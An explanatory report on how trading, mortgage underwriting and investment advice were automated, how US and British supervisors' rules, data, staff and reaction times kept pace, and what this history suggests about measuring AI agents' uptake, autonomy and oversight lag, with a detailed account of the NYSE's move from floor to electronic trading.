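# How fast finance was automated, whether supervisors kept up, and what this implies for overseeing AI agents

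## How trading, lending and investment advice work, and who supervises them

Financial automation is the use of computer programs to do work that brokers, loan officers and investment advisers used to do. Since about 1970 it has reached four jobs in particular: matching buyers of shares with sellers, carrying out very large orders, deciding on loan applications, and running small investment portfolios. Governments already supervised these businesses, and supervisors had to adapt their rules, data, staff and tools as firms changed how they worked. Financial firms have since begun to try out AI agents, which can take on longer tasks than the earlier programs could.

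### A share order, from investor to settlement

Suppose an investor wants to buy 500 shares of a company. The order goes first to a broker, a firm licensed to trade for customers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the share market, explains in *Trade Execution* (2013) that the broker decides where to send each order, although people who trade online often assume they have a direct connection to the market. The broker may choose an exchange, a dealer, an electronic network that matches orders automatically, or another desk at its own firm that fills the order from shares the firm owns.

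A broker owes the customer "best execution", meaning the best terms reasonably available. In the SEC's example, a customer wants to sell 500 shares when the public quote is $20. A broker who finds a buyer at $20.05 gets the customer $25 more. FINRA, the brokerage industry's own supervisory body, says in its guidance *Customer Order Handling* that brokers who do not check each order for best execution must carry out "regular and rigorous" reviews, and that they cannot transfer the duty to anyone else.

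The investor also chooses the type of order. A market order buys or sells at once at the best available price, whatever that is. A limit order sets the worst price the investor will accept, and may never trade. The SEC's *Understanding Order Types* lists about a dozen variations, but these two are enough to explain how an exchange works.

Limit orders that cannot trade yet wait in the order book, the exchange's running list of offers to buy and sell. A small invented one might look like this:

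| Waiting to buy | Waiting to sell |
|---|---|
| 300 shares at $19.98 | 300 shares at $20.00 |
| 500 shares at $19.97 | 400 shares at $20.01 |
| 800 shares at $19.95 | 600 shares at $20.03 |

A market order to buy 500 shares takes the 300 on sale at $20.00 and then 200 of those at $20.01, for a total of $10,002. A limit order to buy 500 shares at $20.00 takes only the 300 on sale at that price. The other 200 wait in the left-hand column as the new best offer to buy. Exchanges generally fill the order with the best price first and, among orders at the same price, the earliest.

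Some of those waiting orders come from ordinary investors, and many come from market makers. The SEC's *Executing an Order* defines a market maker as a firm that stands ready to buy or sell a stock at publicly quoted prices. It earns the spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices. If it buys 300 shares at $19.98 and sells them at $20.00, it makes $6. But if it buys from someone with early word of bad results, it will own shares that are about to fall. Dealers who cannot tell informed customers from the rest therefore charge everybody a wider spread, as *Equity Trading in the 21st Century* (Angel, Harris and Spatt, 2010) explains. Knight Capital, a large electronic trading firm, commissioned that study, though the three finance professors who wrote it kept editorial control. Their account of how the old jobs worked is useful either way, but their enthusiasm for what replaced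 those jobs deserves a little more caution.

People did all of this on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange. A floor broker carried the order to the spot where the stock traded and bargained over it. A specialist assigned to that stock kept its order book, matched the orders, and traded with their firm's own money when no other buyer or seller turned up. Matching software later took over the book, and fast trading programs took over most of the dealing. The SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation* recounts a 1982 demonstration in which a telephoned order took minutes and an electronic one took seconds.

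Large orders need another kind of skill. A pension fund that wants 200,000 shares cannot simply send a market order to the book above, because only 1,300 are for sale there. It also cannot announce what it wants. Traders who learn of a big buyer will buy first and sell to the fund at a higher price, a practice known as front-running, and those already offering shares will withdraw them and ask for more. The fund or its broker therefore employs an execution trader, who decides how to split the order, when to send each piece and whom to tell.

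The execution trader might give part of the order to a floor broker, who would reveal it only to people the broker trusted. Another part might go to a block broker, whose job is to know which large holders might sell if asked. Many fund managers suspected that floor brokers leaked, and Angel and colleagues remark that at best the brokers "cannot keep a straight face". Splitting the order could also give the buyer away, because a long run of purchases suggests that someone is buying a large amount. Deciding the size and timing of the pieces is the part of the job that was later automated.

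A trade is a promise to exchange shares for cash. Settlement is the official transfer of the shares to the buyer's account and the cash to the seller's. In the United States, it has normally taken place one business day after the trade since 28 May 2024, according to the SEC's *New "T+1" Settlement Cycle*. Until settlement, a clearing house stands between the two sides, so neither depends on the other staying solvent.

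### A mortgage application, from form to decision

To apply for a mortgage, a borrower gives a loan officer a form stating their income, debts, savings and the property they want to buy. A processor then gathers the proof: payslips, tax returns, bank statements, a credit report and an appraiser's estimate of the house's value. The file goes to a loan underwriter, who decides whether to approve the loan.

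The underwriter assesses whether the borrower can pay, whether the borrower usually does pay, and whether the house would cover the debt if the payments stopped. The assessment relies heavily on two ratios, and lower is safer for both. Suppose an applicant earns $8,000 a month before tax, would pay $2,000 a month on the mortgage and already pays $600 a month on other debts. The debt-to-income ratio is $2,600 divided by $8,000, or 32.5%. If the loan is $320,000 on a house worth $400,000, the loan-to-value ratio is 80%.

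Many files do not fit the guidelines neatly. An applicant may have a high debt ratio but large savings, or one bad year that an illness explains. Before automated underwriting took over the task, an underwriter had to judge whether the strengths made up for the weaknesses, and two competent underwriters could disagree about the same file. The underwriter could approve the application, reject it, or approve it on conditions, such as a further document.

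US lenders often sell a home loan soon after making it, often to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac. Congress set up these two companies to support the mortgage market, and they package home loans into securities. An underwriter who expects the loan to be sold therefore applies the buyer's standards as well as the lender's, which gave the two companies great influence over lenders' decisions everywhere.

### A client, from first interview to portfolio

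An investment adviser first asks what the client's money is for, when the client will need it, what else the client owns or owes, and how large a loss the client could bear, both financially and emotionally. Based on the answers, the adviser chooses a mix of assets, say 60% shares and 40% bonds, picks funds for each part, and places the orders, which are then carried out as described earlier.

The adviser then has to keep the portfolio close to its target mix. Suppose a client invests $100,000, with 60% in shares and 40% in bonds. If the shares rise by 20% and the bonds don't change in value, the account holds $72,000 in shares out of $112,000. To get back to 60%, the adviser has to sell $4,800 of shares and buy bonds with the proceeds. A computer can do this calculation every day for a million accounts. The client interview is harder to automate. A client may claim to be relaxed about losses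 and then sell everything in the first bad month, and a good adviser tries to anticipate that. A robo-adviser, an online service that manages portfolios by a fixed procedure, typically replaces the interview with a questionnaire.

The attraction is mostly cost. A 1% annual fee on a $20,000 account brings in $200, which pays for little of a professional's time.

### Who writes the rules and who checks

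Congress or Parliament passes a statute that usually sets a general goal, and a regulator then writes the detailed rules. *Who Regulates Whom?* (Labonte, 2023), a guide for members of Congress, separates this rulemaking from supervision and enforcement. Supervision, in the broad sense, means examining a firm's books and procedures, monitoring its reports and data between examinations, and enforcing the rules with fines, orders or the loss of a licence. The distinction matters for judging whether overseers kept up, because an agency can have an excellent rule but no one to check that firms follow it, or plenty of examiners but no rule that fits what they find.

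The US part of the table below is based on the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Financial Services* and includes only the bodies relevant to trading, lending and advice.

| Overseer | Main responsibility |
|---|---|
| SEC (US) | Stock exchanges, brokers, investment advisers and funds |
| Commodity Futures Trading Commission, CFTC (US) | Futures exchanges, futures brokers and most other derivatives |
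| Federal Reserve, Comptroller of the Currency and Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (US) | Safety of banks, divided among them by type of charter |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, CFPB (US) | Consumer protection in lending; supervises nonbank mortgage firms and banks with over $10 billion in assets |
| Federal Housing Finance Agency (US) | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac |
| Financial Conduct Authority, FCA (Britain) | Conduct of financial firms and markets, including mortgage lending and advice |
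| Bank of England (Britain) | Safety of banks, insurers and the largest investment firms; clearing houses |

Futures, which the CFTC oversees, are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. They are a type of derivative, a contract whose value depends on the price of something else.

In the United States, as Labonte points out, a firm's regulator depends more on its legal status than on what it does. Two companies that make the same kind of loan can therefore have different supervisors. Several agencies can also be involved in overseeing one mortgage. A banking agency checks that the lender is financially sound, the CFPB checks that the borrower is treated fairly, and the housing agency supervises the company that buys the loan.

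Bank supervisors and securities regulators also have different powers. Bank examiners can order a bank to stop a risky practice, and their agencies can seize the bank as a last resort. The SEC generally cannot limit the risks that market participants take, because securities law relies mostly on disclosure. Bank supervisors also monitor banks continuously, whereas securities regulators often investigate after a complaint, so they may learn about a new trading program only once something has gone wrong.

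The industry also has its own supervisory bodies. Exchanges write rules for their members and discipline them. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes rules for American brokers and examines them, and the National Futures Association does similar work in futures. These are private organisations funded by fees from the firms they oversee, and the SEC or the CFTC supervises them.

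A firm's own compliance staff work closest to the activity being supervised. FINRA requires every member to have a supervisory system suited to its business, and *GenAI*, its guidance on generative AI, stresses that FINRA's rules apply whatever technology a firm uses. So the first person to notice a problem with a program will probably work for the firm that runs it. Much of a government examiner's job is checking that such a person exists and has the means to act.

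Crises have shaped most of this structure. Labonte observes that Congress usually adds authority after failures and trims it in booms. The SEC followed the crash of 1929, and the CFPB followed the financial crisis of 2007–2009. In 2000 Congress exempted swaps, a kind of privately negotiated derivative, from CFTC regulation, then reversed itself in 2010 after large losses on derivatives at the insurer AIG. But at least one regulator was in place before a boom. Congress created the CFTC in 1974, when futures trading was only about to spread from farm goods to interest rates and share indices.

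A financial supervisor could keep all the powers Congress gave it and still lack the staff to use them. In 2025, the Trump administration tried to halt the CFPB's funding. A federal judge ruled the attempt unlawful and unconstitutional in September 2026, after two other judges had reached similar decisions (Berry, 2026, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*). Plans for mass layoffs at the bureau are on hold until the Senate confirms a permanent director, under an agreement with the staff union (Berry, 2026, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*).

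### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a chain of actions with software tools, rather than by following fixed rules. If someone instructs an execution program to sell 1,000 shares every five minutes and to stop if the price drops below $19.90, anyone who reads those instructions knows what the program will do. An agent asked to cut a fund's airline holdings by Friday at low cost has to work out what to read, which shares to sell and what orders to send, and adjust as results come in. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) describes software automating first rules, then predictions such as credit scores, and now whole workflows, though Gong acknowledges that this is a simplification because firms use all three together. FINRA defines agents as acting "without predefined rules or logic programming", but a firm can still confine an agent within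 trading limits or require a person's approval for more or fewer of its actions. Even so, an examiner cannot predict an agent's conduct from its instructions. Nor can a firm supervise an agent quite like a new employee, because agents lack a person's tacit knowledge and, as FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* warns, may lack the predictability that ordinary supervision assumes.

Specialists, floor brokers, execution traders, loan underwriters and advisers all lost much of their work to machines, at different speeds and under different supervisors. How fast did each change happen, and did the supervisors' rules, data, staff and tools keep pace? Where they fell behind, how many years did they take to catch up? Is any of this history a reliable enough guide to AI agents to estimate how fast their oversight would have to grow?

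## What counts as uptake, autonomy and supervisory lag

Comparing the automation of finance with the growth of its supervision requires three measures. Uptake is how much of an activity machines handle. Autonomy is how much they decide and do without a person approving each action. Supervisory lag is how long supervisors took to catch up. All three are hard to measure precisely, and choosing a different starting date can change a lag by ten years.

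### Uptake: dates and shares

A technology usually exists for years before firms adopt it, and firms may use it for years before it handles much of the work. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches 1960) separates these dates for American farmers' adoption of hybrid corn. The breeding method went back to at least 1918, but large-scale commercial use began only in the early 1930s. Parts of Iowa had 10% of their corn land under hybrid seed in 1936, while parts of Alabama reached that share only after 1948. Good hybrids for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s, so measuring from 1918 makes Alabama's farmers look thirty years slow when they had no good seed to adopt for most of that time.

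Griliches also distinguished the farmers who had tried the seed from the land they planted with it. Almost nobody in Iowa switched a whole farm at first, so the share of farmers using the seed was much higher than the share of land planted with it. Surveys of AI in finance likewise count firms, not the share of loans or trades that AI handles. Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review for Britain's FCA, reports that more than half of firms surveyed were piloting or deploying AI agents, mostly in limited roles. A June 2026 report from the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed them, according to CIO Dive. Counting firms can overstate AI's share of activity. If 60% of lenders, all the same size, use a program for 5% of their loans, the program handles 3% of lending. Counting firms can also understate it. If three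 brokers out of fifty adopt a program and those three handle 60% of all orders, only 6% of brokers have adopted it, but it could be handling as much as 60% of orders.

Even an accurate figure for the automated share of trading depends on what one counts. Suppose programs account for half of all buying and half of all selling, and buyers and sellers are matched at random. Then a program is on both sides of 25% of trades and on at least one side of 75%, so one could accurately call this market 25%, 50% or 75% automated.

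### The S-shaped curve

The share of land under hybrid seed rose slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it neared its final level. Many technologies spread this way, and the usual model is the logistic curve. If *s* is the share of activity and *r* is a constant growth rate, then:

yearly change in *s* = *r* × *s* × (1 − *s*)

Growth is slow at first because few people use the technology, and slow at the end because few people are left to adopt it. Plotting the log-odds, ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), turns the curve into a straight line that rises by *r* every year.

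Marchetti, Meyer and Ausubel (1996), in *Human Population Dynamics Revisited with the Logistic Model*, summarise the speed of a change by the time it takes to go from 10% to 90%:

time from 10% to 90% = ln 81 ÷ *r*

The 81 is the ratio of the odds at 90% (9 to 1) to the odds at 10% (1 to 9). Its natural logarithm is about 4.39.

Suppose the automated share of an invented market goes from 20% to 50% in four years. The log-odds are ln(0.2 ÷ 0.8), or −1.386, at 20% and zero at 50%. They rose by 1.386 in four years, so *r* is 0.347 a year. Dividing 4.39 by 0.347 gives about 12.7 years. With the formula, we can compare this market with another whose records cover only the rise from 40% to 70%.

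Studies do not all use the same endpoints. Griliches quoted the time from 12% to 88%, which is about 9% shorter on the same curve. Ordinary percentage growth is also a poor guide to speed. In the invented market, the automated share grows about 28% a year when it is at 20% but only 3.5% a year when it is at 90%, even though *r* is unchanged. *Electricity in international comparison* (2025) illustrates the same effect with power generation, where a plain share on a logarithmic axis bends as a technology saturates its market. A reader could easily mistake that bend for a loss of momentum.

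### When the ceiling is below 100%

The calculation above works only if the technology eventually takes over everything. By 1959 hybrid seed covered nearly all the corn land in most of the Corn Belt, but in the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas it had levelled off at roughly 30% to 60%, because it was profitable only on the better or irrigated land. Automation in finance may also be unprofitable for some business, such as very large share orders or loans to borrowers with unusual incomes.

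If the invented market has a ceiling of 60%, the readings of 20% and 50% are 33% and 83% of the ceiling, and the log-odds have to use those figures. They rise by 2.30 in four years, so *r* is 0.576 and the duration is 7.6 years instead of 12.7. That is the time the market takes to go from 6% to 54%, which are 10% and 90% of the ceiling. Anyone who had assumed a ceiling of 100% would have forecast a 90% share about six years after the second reading, when the real share would be just under 60%.

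Early figures are little help in estimating the ceiling, the level at which uptake will stop rising. If a share doubles from 5% to 10% in two years, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% gives 19% two years later, and one with a ceiling of 60% gives 18%. These forecasts are too close for a survey to tell apart. Ten years after the 10% reading, however, the curves reach 82% and 55%. This is why *Integrated assessment modelling as a positive science* (2017) warns that determining how fast a technology is spreading requires data from beyond the curve's midpoint. Nobody has such data yet for most uses of AI agents.

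Ceilings can move too. Griliches expected better hybrids to raise them, and Marchetti and colleagues needed two logistic curves to fit England's population, one with a limit of 5 million and a later one that added 48 million. Not every technology follows a symmetrical curve. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (2026) describes the Gompertz curve, on which growth peaks earlier. If an exchange closes its trading floor on a Friday and opens on computers on Monday, no smooth curve fits, and the date of the switch is more useful than a formula.

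### Autonomy: what is left for the person

The Mills review grades autonomy by what the human still does, using five roles adapted from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025).

| Human's role | What the AI does | Example from the review |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps with a task on request | Summarises a product's terms |
| Collaborator | Plans and acts together with the person | Compares savings products while the customer refines the search |
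| Consultant | Leads the work and asks for guidance | Builds a plan for switching accounts and asks for preferences |
| Approver | Prepares or starts actions, and the person authorises the key ones | Prepares a transfer for approval |
| Observer | Acts continuously within agreed limits while the person monitors | Executes actions and logs them for review |

The review defines the middle of this scale inconsistently. In its summary, a "consultant" is a human who decides after the AI has recommended something, but in its later diagram, the AI leads and the human only gives guidance. Other scales name the AI's role instead of the person's. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets out one in which the AI is the "consultant" and acts only when a human calls on it, which is nearly the reverse. The top level also varies. In Feng and colleagues' version, the observer has only an emergency off-switch, whereas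 in Mills's, observers step in when a system goes outside its limits.

A bigger difficulty is that a machine can act without human approval and still have little freedom to decide. A matching engine, the software that pairs buyers with sellers on an exchange, may handle every trade without anyone approving any of them. The humans are observers, so the engine belongs on the top rung. But it decides nothing, because the exchange's rules of price and time settle which waiting orders it must fill. Feng and colleagues allow for such cases by separating autonomy, which they define by the user's involvement, from agency, the capacity to act intentionally. Their example is an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised. It therefore helps overseers to ask how many different things a program could have done, as well as who approved what it did.

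An underwriting program can be the opposite case. It may weigh the applicant's income, debts and credit history and recommend approval before a human underwriter signs. On paper the underwriter is an approver, or even a consultant. But if the underwriter has two minutes for each file and signs every recommendation, the program makes all the decisions that matter. Feng and colleagues worry about this rubber-stamping and point out that an agent that needs one simple approval may be about as risky as one that needs none. Mills likewise argues that firms with a person "in the loop" must also specify what that person should do, what information they get and when they can intervene.

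An examiner can test whether an underwriter is really checking the program's decisions by adding files with known errors to the underwriter's pile. If the underwriter catches only two out of twenty, the sign-off adds little. The rate at which underwriters overrule the program is a weaker test, because an excellent program and a reviewer who has stopped reading could both produce a rate of 1%.

The rung also depends on what counts as one action. A trader who tells an execution program to buy 200,000 shares by the close has approved one order, but the program may then choose the size and timing of 2,000 smaller ones. The trader is an approver if the whole order counts as one action, but an observer if each smaller order does.

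Mills also distinguishes autonomy from automation. If a lender already assesses applications automatically and adds AI to that process, the human role stays the same, so the review counts little change in autonomy. That is consistent with its definition, but the definition misses that a lender hands over more judgement when it replaces a ten-line scorecard with a model nobody can fully explain, even if no employee's job changes.

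### The five parts of supervisory capacity

Supervisory capacity is what an overseer has to work with: legal powers, data, tools, staff, and the ability to step in in time.

Legal powers are the authority to write rules for a firm, inspect it and punish it. These powers may not cover the company that matters. For example, about 26% of British adults trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, according to the survey Mills commissioned, but these tools fall outside the services the FCA regulates. Data are records of who did what and when, in enough detail to reconstruct events. Tools are the software and methods that turn those records into findings. Staff are the people who can understand the findings and question the firm about them. The ability to step in is a way to stop an activity before it does most of its damage, whether by an order, a telephone call or an automatic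 halt.

A shortage of records, software or staff can make the other two useless. A regulator may hold records of every order but have no software that can search them, or may have good software but nobody to follow up its alerts. Headcount alone is a poor measure of capacity. A regulator with flat staffing may be gaining capacity, because one analyst with the right program can screen a million trades overnight. But the same program helps little in judging whether a manager's explanation is honest.

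### Four lags, and when the clock starts

Because the parts grow separately, "did supervisors keep pace?" can have several correct answers for the same market.

| Lag in | Clock starts when | Clock stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | The practice becomes common | A rule that fits it takes effect |
| Data | The practice becomes common | The supervisor receives records that show it |
| Enforcement | A firm breaks a rule | The supervisor imposes a penalty or an order |
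| Reaction time | An event starts to cause harm | A person or an automatic control stops it |

Once a supervisor closes a gap in rules or data, it stays closed at least until the practice changes, but enforcement and reaction times matter in every incident. If a case takes three years and the firm replaces its software every three months, the firm will have replaced the software twelve times by the time it is penalized. If a faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second and an official needs five minutes to get it switched off, it will send 300,000 orders in that time. A new rule shortens those five minutes only if it makes someone install a faster control.

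The FCA's handling of AI agents shows how far measures of supervisory lag can diverge. In Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025), Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, expected consumer products to arrive "in earnest" early in 2026. She said the FCA would apply existing rules, which hold senior managers responsible and require firms to put customers' interests first. The lag in rules is below zero if those rules fit, because they were in force before the products arrived, but it is most of a year if only specific guidance counts, because the FCA published its expectations in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) in November 2026. Neither figure measures reaction time, though Rusu named the pace at which agents act as the main source of new risk.

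The FCA's chair, Ashley Alder, called the regulator's reliance on broad principles "critical" to keeping pace, in International Adviser's *FCA publishes roadmap on how to prepare for next phase*. Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026) reports that Members of Parliament had criticised regulators before the review appeared. Broad principles shorten the lag in rules, perhaps to nothing, but they don't provide supervisors with trading records or examiners.

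The measured supervisory lag can depend more on the chosen starting date than on anything the supervisor did. In the invented market with a ceiling of 100%, the first firm adopted the technology in 1998. The automated share was 20% at the start of 2006 and 50% at the start of 2010, and a fitting rule took effect at the start of 2012.

| Clock starts at | Date | Lag in rules |
|---|---|---|
| First use by a firm | 1998 | 14 years |
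| 10% of activity | 2003 | About 8 years |
| 50% of activity | 2010 | 2 years |
| 90% of activity | 2016 | Rule came about 4 years early |

The top row suits a critic of the regulator, and the third suits the regulator. There is a fair case for starting at a 10% share. Griliches used that level to date the arrival of good hybrid seed in each area, and the order of his dates closely matched the order in which hybrids had first clearly outyielded the old varieties in field tests (rank correlation 0.93). Supervisors would also find it hard to overlook a financial practice with a tenth of the market. But 10% is too late a start if a single firm's program can disrupt a whole market when its share is 1%.

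The full length of a lag is known only once the supervisor has acted. If a practice became common eight years ago and still has no fitting rule, its lag is eight years so far, but an average of completed cases leaves it out. Such an average makes supervisors look faster than they are, because it omits their worst failures.

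## Electronic trading: from the exchange floor to the computer

Starting in 1969, American traders could have a computer match their share orders. Twenty years later, people still executed about 93% of the share volume in companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE). Most of that work moved to computers in the three years or so after October 2006. To forecast uptake from early figures, one needs to know why a working technology spread so slowly at first and then so quickly.

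### How a matching engine works

A matching engine keeps an electronic exchange's order book and applies the same procedure to every new order. Suppose three sellers are waiting:

| Seller | Time of order | Shares | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10:00:01 | 300 | $20.00 |
| B | 10:00:04 | 200 | $20.00 |
| C | 9:58:30 | 400 | $20.01 |

A limit order now arrives to buy 600 shares at up to $20.01. The engine compares that limit with the lowest selling price, $20.00, and finds that a trade is possible. Seller A came first at that price and sells all 300 shares. The engine repeats the comparison, and B sells 200 at the same price. The best remaining price is C's $20.01, which is still within the limit, so C sells 100 shares and leaves 300 on offer. C had waited longest but sold last because the engine ranks orders by price before arrival time. The buyer pays $12,001 in total.

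Even this short procedure involves a choice about who gets what, which someone has to make before a programmer can write the engine. When a block of shares was too large to trade at the NYSE's quoted price, the whole block traded at one "clean-up" price, according to a staff report by the SEC (1989). Under that rule, all three sellers would have received $20.01, and the buyer would have paid $12,006.

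Futures traders stood in a pit and shouted prices, with no queue to decide who traded first. When several people offered the same price, whoever had an order to fill picked among them. Levecq and Weber (1995), in *Electronic Markets and Floor Markets*, explain that this suited "locals", members who traded with their own money for a small profit per trade and tried to close each position within minutes. A local in a hurry could shout louder in the pit, but on a screen has to wait behind everyone who entered the same price earlier. Pit traders also often wrote down different prices or quantities for the same deal. This expensive mistake virtually disappears when one program creates the record for both sides.

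### From the first systems to automatic access

Two electronic trading systems started in 1969. Instinet let large investors and brokers trade with one another through terminals connected by telephone lines. Grody and Levecq (1993), in *Past, Present and Future*, describe a single order book with strict price and time priority, so Instinet had a matching engine from the start. According to SEC staff, the Pacific exchange's SCOREX was the first automated execution system on an American stock exchange. Neither system spread quickly. In 1988, Instinet handled 2.84% of the share volume in the main exchange-listed and Nasdaq stocks.

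Nasdaq followed in 1971, but it only displayed prices. Dealers posted their quotes on screens and made their deals by telephone. Gorham (2011) points out in *The long, promising evolution of screen-based trading* that this protected their income from the spread. Nasdaq added automatic execution for small orders in 1985. In early 1989, automatic execution accounted for 9.2% of trades in the largest Nasdaq stocks and 1.4% of the shares traded.

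The Cincinnati exchange was the first to do without a trading floor, though historians disagree about when. Grody and Levecq date its automation to 1974. The SEC Historical Society describes the 1974 project as a system that displayed competing quotes but did not provide full execution. Gorham writes that the exchange began experimenting with automation in 1976 and closed its floor in 1980. The correct date for full automation is 1980, and the earlier dates probably refer to steps toward it.

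The first attempts to automate the NYSE floor failed. Keith and Grody's *Electronic Automation at the New York Stock Exchange* describes a plan from the early 1970s for brokers to carry battery-powered terminals on their belts, which people on the floor rejected. One senior broker was so annoyed by new shading on the order forms that he tore them up in the middle of the floor and refused to trade until the old ones came back.

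A much simpler system, Designated Order Turnaround (DOT), succeeded in 1976. It sent small orders electronically to the specialist, who executed them as before and reported each trade by marking a card that looked like the familiar ticket. According to Keith and Grody, DOT's designers planned it in about an afternoon, and it was useful even if only some specialists took part. It carried orders of 100 shares at first, but by 1989 it accepted market orders of up to 30,099 shares.

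Electronic order books replaced the specialists' paper ones next. The whole floor had them within 18 months of the 1987 crash, according to the SEC Historical Society. But the economist Larry Harris said the specialists still "had to basically press the button".

The SEC staff estimated in 1989 that people executed 93% of the share volume and 78% of the trades in NYSE-listed stocks. Automatic systems executed the other 7% of shares and 22% of trades. Their share of trades was larger because these systems, most of them at regional exchanges, took only small orders.

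By the early 2000s, the specialists' clerks were reaching the limit of how fast they could type. Pastina and Labovitz (2017) recall in *The Hybrid Market* that the NYSE counted more than 45 million keystrokes in a typical day, with clerks in busy stocks averaging seven or eight a second. Both worked at the exchange, and Pastina helped design its response, the Hybrid Market, which kept the floor but let customers trade without it. WatersTechnology's *NYSE Hybrid Shrinks Turnaround Time* reported that after the first phase, electronic trading made up 15% of the NYSE's total and the average order took 9 seconds, down from 14. The NYSE began offering fully automatic access to its quotes in October 2006 and finished the conversion by mid-2007, after more than two hundred software releases.

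### What changed between 2005 and 2009

The SEC (2010) published a comparison of trading in NYSE-listed stocks before and after the change:

| Measure | 2005 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| NYSE's average execution time, small orders | 10.1 seconds (January) | 0.7 seconds (October) |
| Trades per day, all venues | 2.9 million | 22.1 million |
| Shares traded per day, all venues | 2.1 billion | 5.9 billion |
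| Average trade | 724 shares | 268 shares |
| NYSE's share of volume | 79.1% (January) | 25.1% (October) |

Execution time is the most direct evidence of automation here. *Automation, speed, and stock market quality* (Hendershott and Moulton, 2011) studied the Hybrid Market itself and found the same drop, from 10 seconds to less than one.

The number of trades is harder to interpret. It rose 7.6 times, but the number of shares traded rose only 2.8 times, and the rest of the increase came from smaller trades. A fund that used to buy 10,000 shares in one trade and now buys them in forty increases the number of trades without buying more shares.

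The fall in the NYSE's own share measures competition rather than automation. If the NYSE had installed a matching engine in 1990 and kept all its customers, its share would have stayed near 79% while computers did all the matching. Its share would also have collapsed without any automation if a rival with a bigger floor had drawn those customers away. The 25.1% also excludes NYSE Arca, an electronic exchange the NYSE had bought in 2006, because the SEC's list of trading venues counts it separately. The fall to 25.1% does show how quickly customers moved once they had an alternative.

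A faster market did not necessarily make each trade cheaper. Hendershott and Moulton found that the Hybrid Market made prices more efficient but widened the bid-ask spread, because market makers lost more often to better-informed traders. The SEC cautioned that its own figures did not settle whether long-term investors were better off.

### Why three decades of delay ended in about three years

The exchange was owned by the people whose work the computers would replace. Keith and Grody observe that a company automating its payroll department deals with employees who have little power, whereas a floor member might well sit on the NYSE's board. Members welcomed machines that brought them more orders but resisted machines that could execute orders without them. In 1978, the exchanges set up a network to send orders between New York and the regional markets. The orders travelled electronically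 but were printed for a specialist to execute. Bill Lupien, who had worked on SCOREX and suggested the link, told the SEC Historical Society that it could have been automatic but the NYSE "didn't want to" automate it.

The members' self-interest explains only part of the delay. An electronic order book that the NYSE tried in the early 1970s failed partly because too few orders reached the floor in electronic form. The floor also gave customers a chance of a better price than the quote, which they give up when their orders execute automatically at the quote. According to the SEC staff, as many as 35% of NYSE trades took place between the quoted prices in some conditions. The wider spreads after 2006 suggest that the members were right about the floor's benefits to customers, although the argument also served their own interests.

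Dissatisfied customers could not easily leave, because traders need to be where the other traders are. Suppose a customer would save $10 in fees by buying 10,000 shares on a new exchange. If the exchange has so few orders that the purchase pushes the price up by two cents a share more than it would in New York, the customer pays an extra $200 to save $10. Traders might all prefer the new exchange if they moved together, but nobody wants to move first. Gorham calls the result in futures a "liquidity-driven monopoly".

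Federal rules further strengthened the NYSE's position by restricting "trade-throughs", which are trades at a worse price than another market is displaying. If the NYSE displayed shares for sale at $20.00 and an electronic rival offered them at $20.01, some buyers would have paid the extra cent to trade at once. But the rules protected the NYSE's quote even though a person had to respond to it, and the price might be gone by then.

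The SEC removed that protection for manual quotes with Regulation NMS, a set of rules for the national share market that it adopted in 2005. A quote counted as automated only if it came from a system that could respond to certain orders immediately, with no human involved. An exchange had to label all its other quotes as manual, and rivals could trade at worse prices without honoring those quotes. In practice, the SEC Historical Society notes, rivals could ignore any market that took longer than a second to respond. The NYSE therefore had to automate or lose trading to other markets.

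Regulation NMS probably did more to determine when the NYSE automated than whether it did, since exchanges in other countries automated without it. The SEC called the rule an "important impetus" for the change. Catherine Kinney, the NYSE's president in the mid-2000s, said the exchange was already heading that way because specialists could not have handled the volume. Other obstacles to automation had also gone. Richard Grasso, the chief executive who had defended the specialists, left in September 2003 amid anger over his pay. In 2006 a merger with the electronic market Archipelago turned the NYSE from a members' organisation into a public company. These events are too close together to separate their effects with much confidence.

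The SEC's *Proposed Rescission of Rules 611 and 610(e)* (2026) would end the trade-through restriction, even for automated quotes, and leave more to competition. Sidley's *SEC Proposes Rescission of the Order Protection Rule* (2026), a law firm's summary, ranks this among the biggest proposed changes to the US stock market in two decades. Lyudvig's *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms* (2026) reports that changes to Regulation NMS could come in early 2027.

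### Futures pits and exchanges abroad

In futures, the quickest way to automate was to open a new exchange without a floor. Eight of the first ten fully electronic futures and options exchanges on Gorham's list started that way. Seven New Zealand wool traders, spread over four cities, could not agree which city should host their exchange, so in 1985 they made it electronic. An earlier electronic exchange, INTEX in Bermuda, failed, partly because the Chicago exchanges hinted to brokers that they could lose their best booths on the Chicago floors if they did business on INTEX.

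The decisive contest was over futures on German government bonds. London's futures exchange, LIFFE, traded them in a pit and had built up one of the world's most active markets. In 1990 a new electronic exchange, the Deutsche Terminbörse (DTB), offered the same product. For years LIFFE kept about two-thirds of the business, consistent with the liquidity argument. This was another long stalemate, and a regulator's decision helped to end it. In 1996 the CFTC allowed DTB to put terminals in the United States, and DTB cut its fees and gave foreign traders free terminals. By the end of 1998, LIFFE's volume in the product had fallen to almost nothing.

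Levecq and Weber compared futures and options contracts worldwide from 1990 to 1994 and found that those traded on screens grew faster. But many electronic exchanges were new and had started from a small base, so this is weaker evidence than the German contest, in which the two exchanges sold the same product.

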